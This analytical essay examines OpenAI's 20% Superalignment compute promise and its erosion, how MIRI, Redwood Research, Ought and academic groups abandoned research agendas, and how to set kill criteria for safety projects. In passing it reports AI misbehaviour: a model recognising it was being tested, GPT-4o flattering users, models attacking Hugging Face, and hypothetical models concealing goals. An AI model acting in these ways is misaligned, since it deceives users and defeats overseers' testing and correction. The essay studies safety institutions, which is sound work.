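In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

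OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more powerful systems. It would first need a way to train this automated researcher on tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided. To do this, it planned to have other AI systems help with the judging and to study how models carry over what they learn from easy tasks to hard ones. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques caught them.

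This plan left much open. OpenAI expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike said the team would try all the techniques for AI-assisted judging and compare them. The team was more firmly committed to a general strategy of turning computing power into progress on alignment, which required a lot of chips.

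Leike told Filan that the 20% figure also had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that people would have doubted a much larger one because the company still wanted to train leading models. OpenAI used the announcement to recruit successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. The team had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

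Leike also told Filan that after two years the team should know which techniques to use, and after three it should have the automated researcher mostly finished. He said that if the team missed the final goal, it would have to tell the public and might need to change its approach.

### What the 20% covered

In another 2023 interview, Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant the chips OpenAI could already use plus those it had ordered, but not later purchases. He also said the computing power was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", because another team might be better at running a method on a large scale. The announcement supports both readings. In its opening lines, OpenAI introduces the team and then promises the compute to "this effort", but later it promises the compute to the problem and expects many teams to contribute.

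It was even less clear when the team would get its 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source familiar with the team's work said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The team lasted about ten months, and its share for the first year could have been anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on the schedule.

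| Reading of the promise | Due in the first 10 months | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 16.7 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 4.2 units | 20 units |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 0.8 units | 20 units |

Allocating 5 units in those ten months would have been a serious breach under the first reading and more than enough under the others.

As OpenAI's total computing power grows, the promise becomes a smaller share of it. If that total doubled every year from 100 units, OpenAI would have 1,500 units over the four years. A promise of 80 units would be about 5% of this, and a promise of 20 units just over 1%. One of Wiblin's listeners raised this concern at the time. Leike answered that the promise should be compared with what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, and that the increase was much more than threefold.

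### Whether the compute arrived

In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023. It had no reserved share and got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Executives also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

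The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage is well supported. Nobody has published the share of compute the team received. The team published one notable paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

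OpenAI disbanded the team the week Sutskever and Leike left, ten months into a four-year programme, and told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that this change had begun "weeks ago", so the resignations may not have prompted it.

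Five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July to ask whether the company would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was allocating. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the senators that OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years. Kwon maintained in his letter that the promise had always applied to the whole company rather than one team. Altman also said this publicly in a post of 1 August, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, where he restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

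OpenAI said in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike had said much the same to Wiblin. But the promised compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. By August 2024, OpenAI was describing the promise as covering safety in general, which is much easier to satisfy. Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than the original, while Kwon's letter kept that limit.

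On the most lenient reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to spend the 20%, so it could have denied almost everything the team asked for without yet breaking its promise.

### Lock-in, weak commitment or a change of leadership

OpenAI ended the programme with more than three years left, which is close to the opposite of being locked in by its promise. Lock-in would have meant keeping the team going after a better agenda appeared, because of the people it had hired or the embarrassment of reversing. There is also little sign of a decisive finding against the research plan. Kahn describes the December experiments as successful. Nor did Leike leave because he had come to think the problem unimportant. Goldman (2024) quotes a parting message in which he urged OpenAI's employees to treat their work with suitable gravity.

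In November 2023, Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them said the shortage got worse after this. One disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

One source disagrees about when the trouble began, so the timing is uncertain, but it matters less than it might seem. If the team had really had compute reserved for it, it wouldn't have needed an influential leader to argue for it every quarter. Losing Sutskever probably exposed a commitment that had been weak all along. A new executive with different priorities could then let the promise lapse without formally cancelling it.

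OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about what kind of research was useful. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Brockman described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raises the possibility that the company had decided it had overestimated the risk. Either change of view could justify moving people, but neither explains why the team was short of chips while the promise still stood, or why OpenAI never announced that it was replacing the original goal.

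### What outlasted the team

After closing the team in May 2024, OpenAI still employed most of its researchers and could reassign them, but it could not make them stay. By August, according to a former researcher's account in Fortune (2024), nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left. They included Collin Burns, who had led the team's work on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. A company that recruits people by promising to work on a problem can lose them when it drops the problem, and rebuilding the group will take longer than closing it did.

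OpenAI's promises to its suppliers have much more force, because a supplier can generally enforce a contract in court, while a research team that has been promised chips can only complain or resign. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the $20 billion of annualised revenue she gives for 2025, though the payments won't fall evenly and revenue may grow quickly.

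These contracts commit OpenAI to buying computing power, but not to using it for any particular purpose. The company could give a fifth of the chips to safety research, but it needs revenue from customers to pay for them, and it can't rent out chips reserved for alignment or use them to train a better product. A company can therefore have a huge long-term reservation of compute and still tell a safety team each quarter that none is available.

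### Later commitments

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The goal includes a problem, a broad method and a date, but no amount of resources. It doesn't specify which tools to use, so Anthropic could give up on SAEs, as Google DeepMind's team largely did, and still pursue it.

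As of December 2026, Anthropic has between a few weeks and about a year left to meet its goal of interpretability tools that catch most model problems, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. The company's researchers have used interpretability to expose misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed, as in the earlier case of a model that recognised when it was being tested. This is progress, but one such success doesn't show that the tools catch most problems. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to compare the results against, so Anthropic and its critics could disagree in 2027 about whether the same results met the goal.

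In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date is close to Leike's earlier target of mostly finishing the automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. In 2023, Leike expected AI companies to automate the running of machine-learning experiments anyway, and thought the Superalignment team's job was to automate the parts peculiar to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would make AI systems easier to oversee. After closing the team, OpenAI continued to pursue automated research, but for AI research in general.

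The September date has passed, but "intern" is a loose standard that a company could reasonably apply to anything from a good coding assistant to a system that carries out whole projects. OpenAI's leaders behave as if automated research is advancing fast. In *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, thought laboratories might need to slow down because automated research was advancing while monitoring became less reliable. Commercial competition pushes the company towards this goal with or without an announced date, so the case is weak evidence of how much the promise itself influences the company.

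OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a more conditional commitment. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the company has promised to watch for. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused some frontier training and expanded monitoring, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause.

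In this case OpenAI did give up computing power for safety, and quickly. The framework may not have been the reason, because OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face and the company would have been under pressure to act even without a framework. OpenAI also needed the measures to continue developing the model. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had asked for chips to study systems that didn't yet exist, which executives could always put off.

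The 2026 overhead also shows how little the 2024 version of the promise requires. If monitoring uses 20 units of compute for every 100 units of other work, it takes up about 17% of the total. OpenAI could count this as a company-wide safety effort and meet most of the 20% commitment without giving any compute to research on aligning superintelligence. Monitoring may well be the better use of the chips in an emergency, but the company promised something different in 2023.

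| Commitment | What it names | Date | Resources named | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | A problem and a flexible research plan | July 2027 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Team closed in 2024, promise extended to all safety work |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | A problem and a broad method | 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| OpenAI's automated research goals | A system to build | September 2026 and March 2028 | Hundreds of thousands of chips for the first stage | First date passed, second still ahead |
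| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | None | None | Some training paused in August 2026 and monitoring expanded |

### When a bad method is better than a loose promise

A company that publicly commits to a particular safety method may keep funding it even after a decisive finding that the method doesn't work. A company that promises only to take safety seriously can change methods at once, but it can also move computing power from safety research to products. Which kind of promise is worse depends on how much of the safety budget would remain after such a finding.

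As before, let v be the value of a unit of work on the old method and w the value of a unit on the better one. A company bound to the old method spends its whole safety budget B and gets vB. A company with a loose promise uses the better method but keeps only a share r of the budget for safety, so it gets wrB. The loose promise is better only if

r > v / w.

If the old method is a third as useful as the new one, the loose promise is better as long as more than a third of the budget survives. If only a tenth survives, safety would have gained more from the old method. The formula leaves out the resources used in switching, which would make the loose promise look slightly worse.

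A promise that commits a company to a problem and a budget but leaves the method open would yield wB, which is better than either alternative. The Superalignment promise, as written, had roughly this form. It failed because the budget was vague and nothing prevented executives from refusing the team's requests.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some theoretical support for fixing the safety budget early. In its model, a company divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and customers. Among rules that give safety a constant share, the company loses little by committing to one before anyone knows which safety technology will work. In the baseline case, taking safety compute from customers and spending it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the danger is smaller to begin with, the chance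 falls from 25% to 14%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, but the advantage of early spending counts against reading OpenAI's pledge as letting it leave most of the 20% until the fourth year.

Gan's result has an exception, which is that early commitment can be harmful if safety work also makes AI more capable. This happens in practice. Leike told Filan that training models on human feedback, which began as alignment research, had made them much more commercially valuable. Companies have an incentive to fund this kind of work anyway, and to count it towards a safety budget. They would therefore need to specify in any promise which work counts, and probably exclude work that a product team would have funded regardless.

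A binding promise to give safety research a share of a company's compute would need to name the total from which the share is calculated, say how much is due each year, and put someone in charge of the chips who doesn't also run the products. An outside auditor could check the amounts without publishing the company's plans. At OpenAI, the executives who turned down the safety team's requests for chips were also responsible for the company's other research and technology, so they had other uses for those chips.

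A fixed budget can still be wasteful. Leike admitted in July 2023 that the team had a lot of work to do before it would know how to spend 20% of OpenAI's compute wisely. Researchers who must use their chips or lose them will favour experiments that need many chips, even if a small theoretical project would be more useful. Letting a team carry unused compute into the next year or exchange some of its chips for salaries would reduce this pressure. The problem the budget was meant for may also become less urgent than a new one, as when a new model turns out to be dangerous in a way the company didn't foresee when it made the promise. The company could then move the budget to the new problem, as long as it publicly says so and explains why.

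## How quickly companies, universities and nonprofits have changed direction

The nonprofits MIRI, Redwood Research and Ought each gave up a line of AI safety research and later explained why, in enough detail to date most of the steps. By contrast, OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team can't show how fast the company responds to an unfavorable research result, because at the time it had published none that counted against the team's plan.

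Comparing cases requires the same four facts about each: when the contrary evidence appeared, when the organisation first acknowledged it publicly, when it moved people or money, and which parts of the old work continued. The reallocation lag is the time between the first date and the third.

### MIRI's search for another plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to aligning such systems. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI concentrated on the mathematical foundations of agency from 2013, then moved its main effort in 2017 to a new programme that involved much more engineering. Its researchers hoped to find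 foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train neural networks.

MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders know of its progress only from MIRI's reports. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. But he thought advanced AI might arrive before work at that pace could matter, so there was reason to stop even if the theory was sound.

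MIRI was not short of money, having received about $6.4 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser partly because it wanted firmer plans before asking for more. Some of the programme's staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the change as scaling the work back.

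The institute had no better agenda to move to. Its leaders were still pessimistic about most other groups' alignment proposals, and they spent 2021 and 2022 looking for new plans, supporting smaller projects and debating with other researchers, which looks more like a search than a delay. The failure announced in 2020 was probably not a decisive finding by the definition used here, because it lowered the value of the old programme without identifying a better one.

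MIRI's top priority changed again in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which made them doubt even more that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. In a poll that autumn, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, and that it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It moved into policy more because of shorter timelines and political interest than because of slow research, which had caused its retreat in 2020.

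MIRI's shift from alignment research towards communications and governance took up much of 2024. It created a communications team and a Technical Governance Team, and its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, became chief executive around the same time, according to MIRI's newsletter. In a reply to a post by Roko, a member of the communications team said the change was a large part of why MIRI had looked quiet from outside that year, and that it now did much less alignment research. MIRI (2024) reported reserves for about two years, so a lack of money had not forced the change. One staff member disagreed with it, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and should remain a substantial focus.

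In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said a big research push had been the right bet, even though it "didn't pan out" and had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, later than the dates in the official account. A reasonable bet can fail, so a poor result doesn't prove that an organisation was wrong to start the work or slow to stop it.

### Redwood Research's first two agendas

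Redwood Research began empirical safety research in mid-2021. Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, had previously worked on MIRI's 2017 programme. In Redwood's first project, staff trained a classifier to stop a language model from describing injuries when it continued fan fiction. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those examples. The team wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed.

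In September 2022, Redwood Research conceded that the classifier had fallen "well short" of its target. It still failed on randomly sampled prompts, and adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate. A colleague spent about 40 minutes producing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

Redwood's team did not think it had shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because its own choices might explain the result. It had updated the model only once while collecting examples with its best tools, and the contractors had mostly found borderline cases instead of flagrant ones. The team therefore continued with simpler tasks that a computer could check, and gave up after several more months of slow progress.

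An earlier post had made the project sound more successful than it was, and Redwood apologised after critics objected. Speaking with Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris recalls feeling pressure to look strong and competent because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits. By late 2021, Redwood's leaders had already decided that the project was going well, a judgment Shlegeris now considers a little premature, and had started a second line of work on interpretability.

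Redwood left interpretability after clearer evidence. Its researchers had developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring explanations of a model's behaviour. In late 2022 they applied it to explanations proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Ryan Greenblatt had also been studying how models with only two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He found that the models used many small rules of thumb that together had no simple description.

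That December, Shlegeris spent part of a week's break in Redwood's interpretability course considering whether the field deserved so much effort. Redwood's team then listed problems that might require knowledge of a model's internals. For most of them, it could see an easier approach than the detailed explanations it had been trying to produce. In the first half of 2023, it looked for tasks where knowledge of internals would beat simpler methods, but the simpler methods often did best on the projects it tried.

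Later that year, Redwood turned to AI control, now its best-known agenda, because of a conversation with the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra about how to align AI with the methods then available. The first control project took about four months, with two or three people working on it at a time.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt mostly attribute the change to research results and to thinking harder about what would be useful. They recorded the podcast in 2025, so hindsight may have made their account neater, but they also criticize Redwood's choices. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, while Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected and become too wary of ambitious research.

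### Ought's move to Elicit

Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve a hard problem even if each member sees only a small part of it. If this worked, people might be able to supervise AI systems whose reasoning was too complicated for any one person to follow. In October 2019, Ought reported that it had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work.

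In the main experiment described in Ought (2020), an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each rated one step of the argument. The method classified a claim as true only if every step passed.

Ought analysed arguments about 49 reviews. The method classified 69% of the claims correctly with settings chosen after the results were in, but as few as 55% with other settings. Guessing would have got about half right. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form" but thought that larger arguments and better instructions would help.

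Ought published these findings on 11 January 2020, along with ideas for further experiments. But it had already ended the experiments at the end of 2019, as it mentioned when introducing its next project, a tool for forecasters called Elicit. Commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai later asked whether this had been the last update. The results did not seem conclusive to Dai, who could find no sign of the further experiments Ought had discussed. Someone relying on the January report could easily have believed that the agenda was still active.

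While working on forecasting, Ought's staff noticed that forecasters were held back less by their software than by a lack of good research. They turned Elicit into an assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers, and by August 2022 about 10,000 people were using it each month. Ought said that month that it was building a product because users provided faster feedback, the product suited the team's methods, and the team liked building things.

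None of those reasons counts against factored cognition, and Ought kept the idea. For instance, to find out whether a study was double-blind, a system could first check whether each paragraph mentioned a placebo. In *Elicit*, Ought still planned to supervise a model's reasoning and not just its results. This was only a partial reallocation, because Ought had stopped one kind of experiment and changed how it pursued the same agenda.

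Money was a bigger reason for the next step. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that its board had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with both a social and a commercial purpose. The new company could raise investment more easily and had already raised $9 million. Most of Ought's staff moved to it, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit said that more than 200,000 researchers were using its product every month by then.

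The board's three members could approve the sale without disowning the original research, because the new company had the same mission. They might otherwise have wanted to protect that research, since Owain Evans had helped run the film-review experiment and Paul Christiano had donated $900,000 to Ought.

### SAE research in universities

Academic cases are harder to date because professors rarely announce a change of topic. Simply comparing the number of papers on SAEs before and after March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team announced its withdrawal, would be misleading. Many papers from the following months were already under way, and a search for the term returns papers critical of SAEs as well as papers that support them.

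Korznikov and colleagues illustrate the second problem. They cite ten critical studies of SAEs from 2025 alone, all of which would raise the count. Korznikov also led work on a new SAE design in 2025, before the team's comparison of SAEs with partly random versions appeared in February 2026. Their paper includes a procedure for testing future designs, so they evidently expected more designs. Research on SAEs thus continued for at least 11 months after Google DeepMind's announcement, but some of the researchers were checking whether earlier results were real.

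Christopher Potts's group at Stanford produced some of the evidence against SAEs. In 2024, Jing Huang and others in the group published a test of whether interpretability methods can make precise edits to a model. Early in 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Potts and colleagues found that simpler methods steered models better than SAEs did.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts accepted that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals. Potts thought that anyone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on adversarial tests of its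 behaviour in the near term, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

Potts nevertheless wanted interpretability research to continue much as before. In the essay, Potts recommends deeper theory and more practical successes, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Part of the argument is that neural networks were once ridiculed too. That is a good reason not to dismiss a field outright, but many ideas have stayed unpopular because they were wrong.

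A university group that works on interpretability can keep its method and change its purpose, because interpretability is also useful in linguistics and cognitive science. A nonprofit that raises money to reduce risks from AI can't do this as easily. If Potts's group continues its interpretability work for scientific reasons, this isn't evidence of inertia, though someone counting safety researchers might record it as inertia.

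### Candidate genes for depression

Research on the genetics of depression is an example outside AI where the contrary evidence eventually became very strong. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene that seems likely to matter and test whether people with a certain version of it are more often depressed. A famous 2003 study of 847 New Zealanders reported that one version of a gene involved in transporting serotonin made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

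In 2009, Risch and colleagues combined 14 studies with more than 14,000 participants and found no evidence that a variant of the serotonin transporter gene makes people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. In 2011, Karg and colleagues examined 54 studies and concluded that it does, so a researcher who wanted to continue studying the effect could cite the second review.

Border and colleagues settled the matter much more firmly in 2019. They tested 18 genes that researchers had each studied at least ten times in connection with depression, using samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the commonly studied variants affected depression, alone or in combination with hardships such as childhood abuse. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

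Border and colleagues noted that interest in these hypotheses was still strong ten years after the first large review found nothing. Because the reviews conflict, 2009 is a debatable start for the lag, and 2019 is a much safer one. Like research on small image perturbations, the early studies were also fairly cheap, and each could yield a publishable result.

### The dates compared

In the table, a blank cell means that the sources don't support a date.

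| Case | Contrary evidence | First public acknowledgement | Resources moved | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, SAEs | February 2025 | March 2025 | 2025 | SAEs as a tool for exploring models |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | | May 2024 | May 2024 | Safety research in other teams |
| MIRI, 2017 research programme | By December 2019 | December 2019 | From December 2020 | Attempts to rescue the programme |
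| MIRI, move to policy | 2023 | January 2024 | 2023–2024 | Some alignment research |
| Redwood, adversarial training | 2022 | September 2022 | | Simpler tasks for several months |
| Redwood, interpretability | Late 2022 | | First half of 2023 | Some work on model internals |
| Ought, factored evaluation | 2019 | January 2020 | End of 2019 | Factored cognition within Elicit |
| Potts's group, interpretability for safety | Early 2025 | August 2025 | | Interpretability research |
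| Small image perturbations | July 2018 | | | New papers in October 2026 |
| Candidate genes for depression | 2009, and more firmly 2019 | | | Strong interest in 2019 |

Even when the dates are reliable, the lag depends on which events it is measured between. MIRI scaled back its 2017 programme 12 months after first admitting disappointment, and announced a replacement about four years after that admission. If the decisive finding came only in 2023, when policy began to look better than research, the lag was less than a year.

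Some dates are also less certain than they look. Ought's experiment was inconclusive, so "2019" marks when the evidence arrived, not when it became decisive. Most of the dates reflect when organisations chose to publish. MIRI's researchers, for example, may have had serious doubts long before December 2019 that nobody outside could have known about.

### Whether the type of institution matters

The table compares single teams at companies and nonprofits, which moved within a year or so, with entire academic fields, which took a decade. A field can seem slow to move even when most of its groups leave quickly. Suppose 100 independent groups work on an agenda, and half of those remaining leave each year after a decisive finding. The typical group leaves within a year, but about three are still publishing after five years, and an outsider who searches for papers will conclude that the field has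 not moved. If new groups join, the field will look even slower.

The type of institution can't explain why Redwood found a new agenda faster than MIRI. Both were small nonprofits whose research leaders could decide what to work on, and Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both. Redwood found its new agenda within about a year of its disappointing interpretability scores, while MIRI took at least two years after admitting that its programme had failed.

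How easily staff could reuse their skills is a better explanation. Redwood's staff still ran experiments on language models after they moved to control, just as Google DeepMind's researchers still examined models' internals after they reduced their work on SAEs. MIRI went from technical research to persuading governments, and had to build new teams. One reader of its strategy update asked whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could do such different work. MIRI's leaders also had a much lower opinion of the alternatives, which would have slowed them down even if staff could have retrained immediately.

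Clearer evidence seems to have helped too. Redwood's leaders could blame the injury classifier's failure on poor execution, so they continued with adversarial training. Causal scrubbing let them score other researchers' explanations as well as their own, and those results were harder to excuse. The people and the organisation were largely the same in both cases, but by late 2022 they had already been through one disappointing project, which may have made them readier to give up on a second.

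Leadership mattered in all three nonprofits because the people who lost confidence in their agenda had the authority to change it. Soares ran MIRI, and Shlegeris helped run Redwood. A junior researcher with the same doubts might have had to leave to change agenda. Shlegeris had earlier done something similar when he left MIRI's unsuccessful programme to start new work at Redwood. A table of organisations will not show such moves, although many researchers may leave an agenda this way.

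The type of institution may still affect how much the other factors matter. OpenAI could close a team whose research was going well, and the British agency ARIA could move money between projects, while a professor has more freedom to keep a method and find another use for it. Nobody can separate these effects with much confidence, because there are only a handful of cases and none includes a university group whose change of direction is well dated from start to finish.

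### The groups that never explained themselves

Public changes of direction are much easier to find than cases where an organisation carried on as before, because an organisation that changes course usually has to explain itself to donors, staff and recruits. Leaders who carry on have nothing to announce, and may not even realise that they made a choice.

Published accounts can badly overstate how quickly groups change direction if the groups that change are more likely to write about it. Suppose 100 groups receive strong evidence against their agendas, and only 20 change direction within a year. If half of those 20 publish an account of the change, and 5% of the other 80 publish an account of why they stayed, there will be ten accounts of rapid change and four of staying. Of the 14 groups that published, 71% changed direction within a year, compared with 20% of all 100 groups.

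Published accounts also come disproportionately from organisations that survived. Redwood can discuss its mistakes for four hours because it found a successful agenda and still has an audience. A laboratory that left a poor agenda for a worse one may have closed without writing about it, and its former staff have little reason to revisit the decision. The three nonprofits also value public self-criticism more than most research groups do, so their speed is probably a poor guide to what is typical.

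A fairer sample would start from the evidence instead of the announcements, so that groups that changed nothing counted as much as those that wrote about changing. For example, someone could list every group that published on sparse autoencoders in the year before the negative results of early 2025, and ask each how many people were still doing that work 6, 12 and 24 months after those results.

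## Setting conditions for stopping before the results arrive

A team that waits for a bad result before deciding how to respond will find it easy to make excuses for continuing. It can instead set a kill criterion, which is a condition, chosen before results arrive, under which a project will stop or shrink. The criterion includes a measure, a threshold, a date, and an action that a named person will take if the project misses the threshold.

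A milestone usually has a measure and a date, but nothing has to happen if the team misses it. Leike's expectation that the Superalignment team would know which techniques to use after two years was this kind of milestone. A review has a date and a decision-maker but no threshold, so people can argue afterwards about whether the results were good enough. A vague intention to reconsider if things go badly has none of the four parts.

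### A bad criterion and a better one

Suppose five researchers are building an interpretability tool to find goals that a model conceals. A bad criterion would be: "We will reconsider the project next year if the tool's features have not become much more interpretable." The word "much" sets no threshold, and no one is responsible for acting on the result. The measure is also weak, since features from models with random parameters can score well on it.

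A better criterion would be: "By 30 June, an investigator using the tool must identify the hidden goal in at least 6 of 10 models that another team has trained. Otherwise, on 1 July, the head of research will move four of the five researchers to the monitoring project, and the fifth will write up the results." The investigator must not know the goals in advance. A threshold of 6 makes sense if simpler methods, such as prompting, find about 4 goals in 10, because the tool has to outperform them to justify the extra resources it uses.

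Ten models make a small test, so luck will matter. A tool that finds 70% of such goals in the long run would pass about 85% of the time. One that finds only 40%, no better than the simpler methods, would still pass about 17% of the time. The team can calculate both figures before starting, and test the tool on more models if it wants fewer mistakes.

### How often a criterion ends the wrong project

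Suppose 30 of every 100 methods are sound, meaning that further work on them would be worthwhile. On a test, 80% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones pass, and a laboratory stops work on every method that fails.

| | Pass and continue | Fail and stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sound methods | 24 | 6 |
| 70 unsound methods | 14 | 56 |

Out of every 100 methods, the laboratory ends 6 that are sound and continues 14 that are unsound. Only 6 of the 62 methods that fail are sound, so a method that fails has about a 10% chance of being sound. Of the 38 that pass, 63% are sound, compared with 30% of all methods at the start.

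The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If A is the cost of stopping a sound method and B is the cost of continuing an unsound one, stopping after a failure is right when

6 × A < 56 × B,

that is, unless A is more than about nine times B. The value of B depends largely on what the researchers would do instead. If they have a promising alternative, another year on an unsound method is expensive.

The harm these mistakes do should also determine how hard the test is to pass. Suppose a strict version passes 60% of sound methods and 10% of unsound ones, while a lenient version passes 90% and 40%. The last three columns of the table give the total harm from mistakes per 100 methods, with B set at 1.

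| Version | Sound methods stopped | Unsound methods continued | Cost if A = 1 | Cost if A = 3 | Cost if A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 7 | 19 | 43 | 127 |
| Original | 6 | 14 | 20 | 32 | 74 |
| Lenient | 3 | 28 | 31 | 37 | 58 |

The strict version is narrowly best if keeping an unsound method is as bad as dropping a sound one, and the lenient version is best if dropping a sound one is ten times worse. A laboratory should therefore set a lower pass mark when it is the only one studying a method than when nine others are studying it too, since the others could correct its mistake if it dropped a sound method.

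### Futility rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have developed stopping rules much further than AI researchers have. In a clinical trial, a futility rule lets the organisers stop partway through if the treatment is unlikely to show a benefit, which saves money and spares patients a useless treatment. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) recommends writing the rule down before the trial starts and having an impartial board review the interim results.

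Many rules use conditional power, the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula

conditional power = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)).

Here t is the share of the planned data already collected. The current z-score, z, measures how far the treatment is ahead of the control relative to chance variation, and θ is the z-score the organisers expect at the end. The final z-score must be at least 1.96 for the trial to count as significant, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

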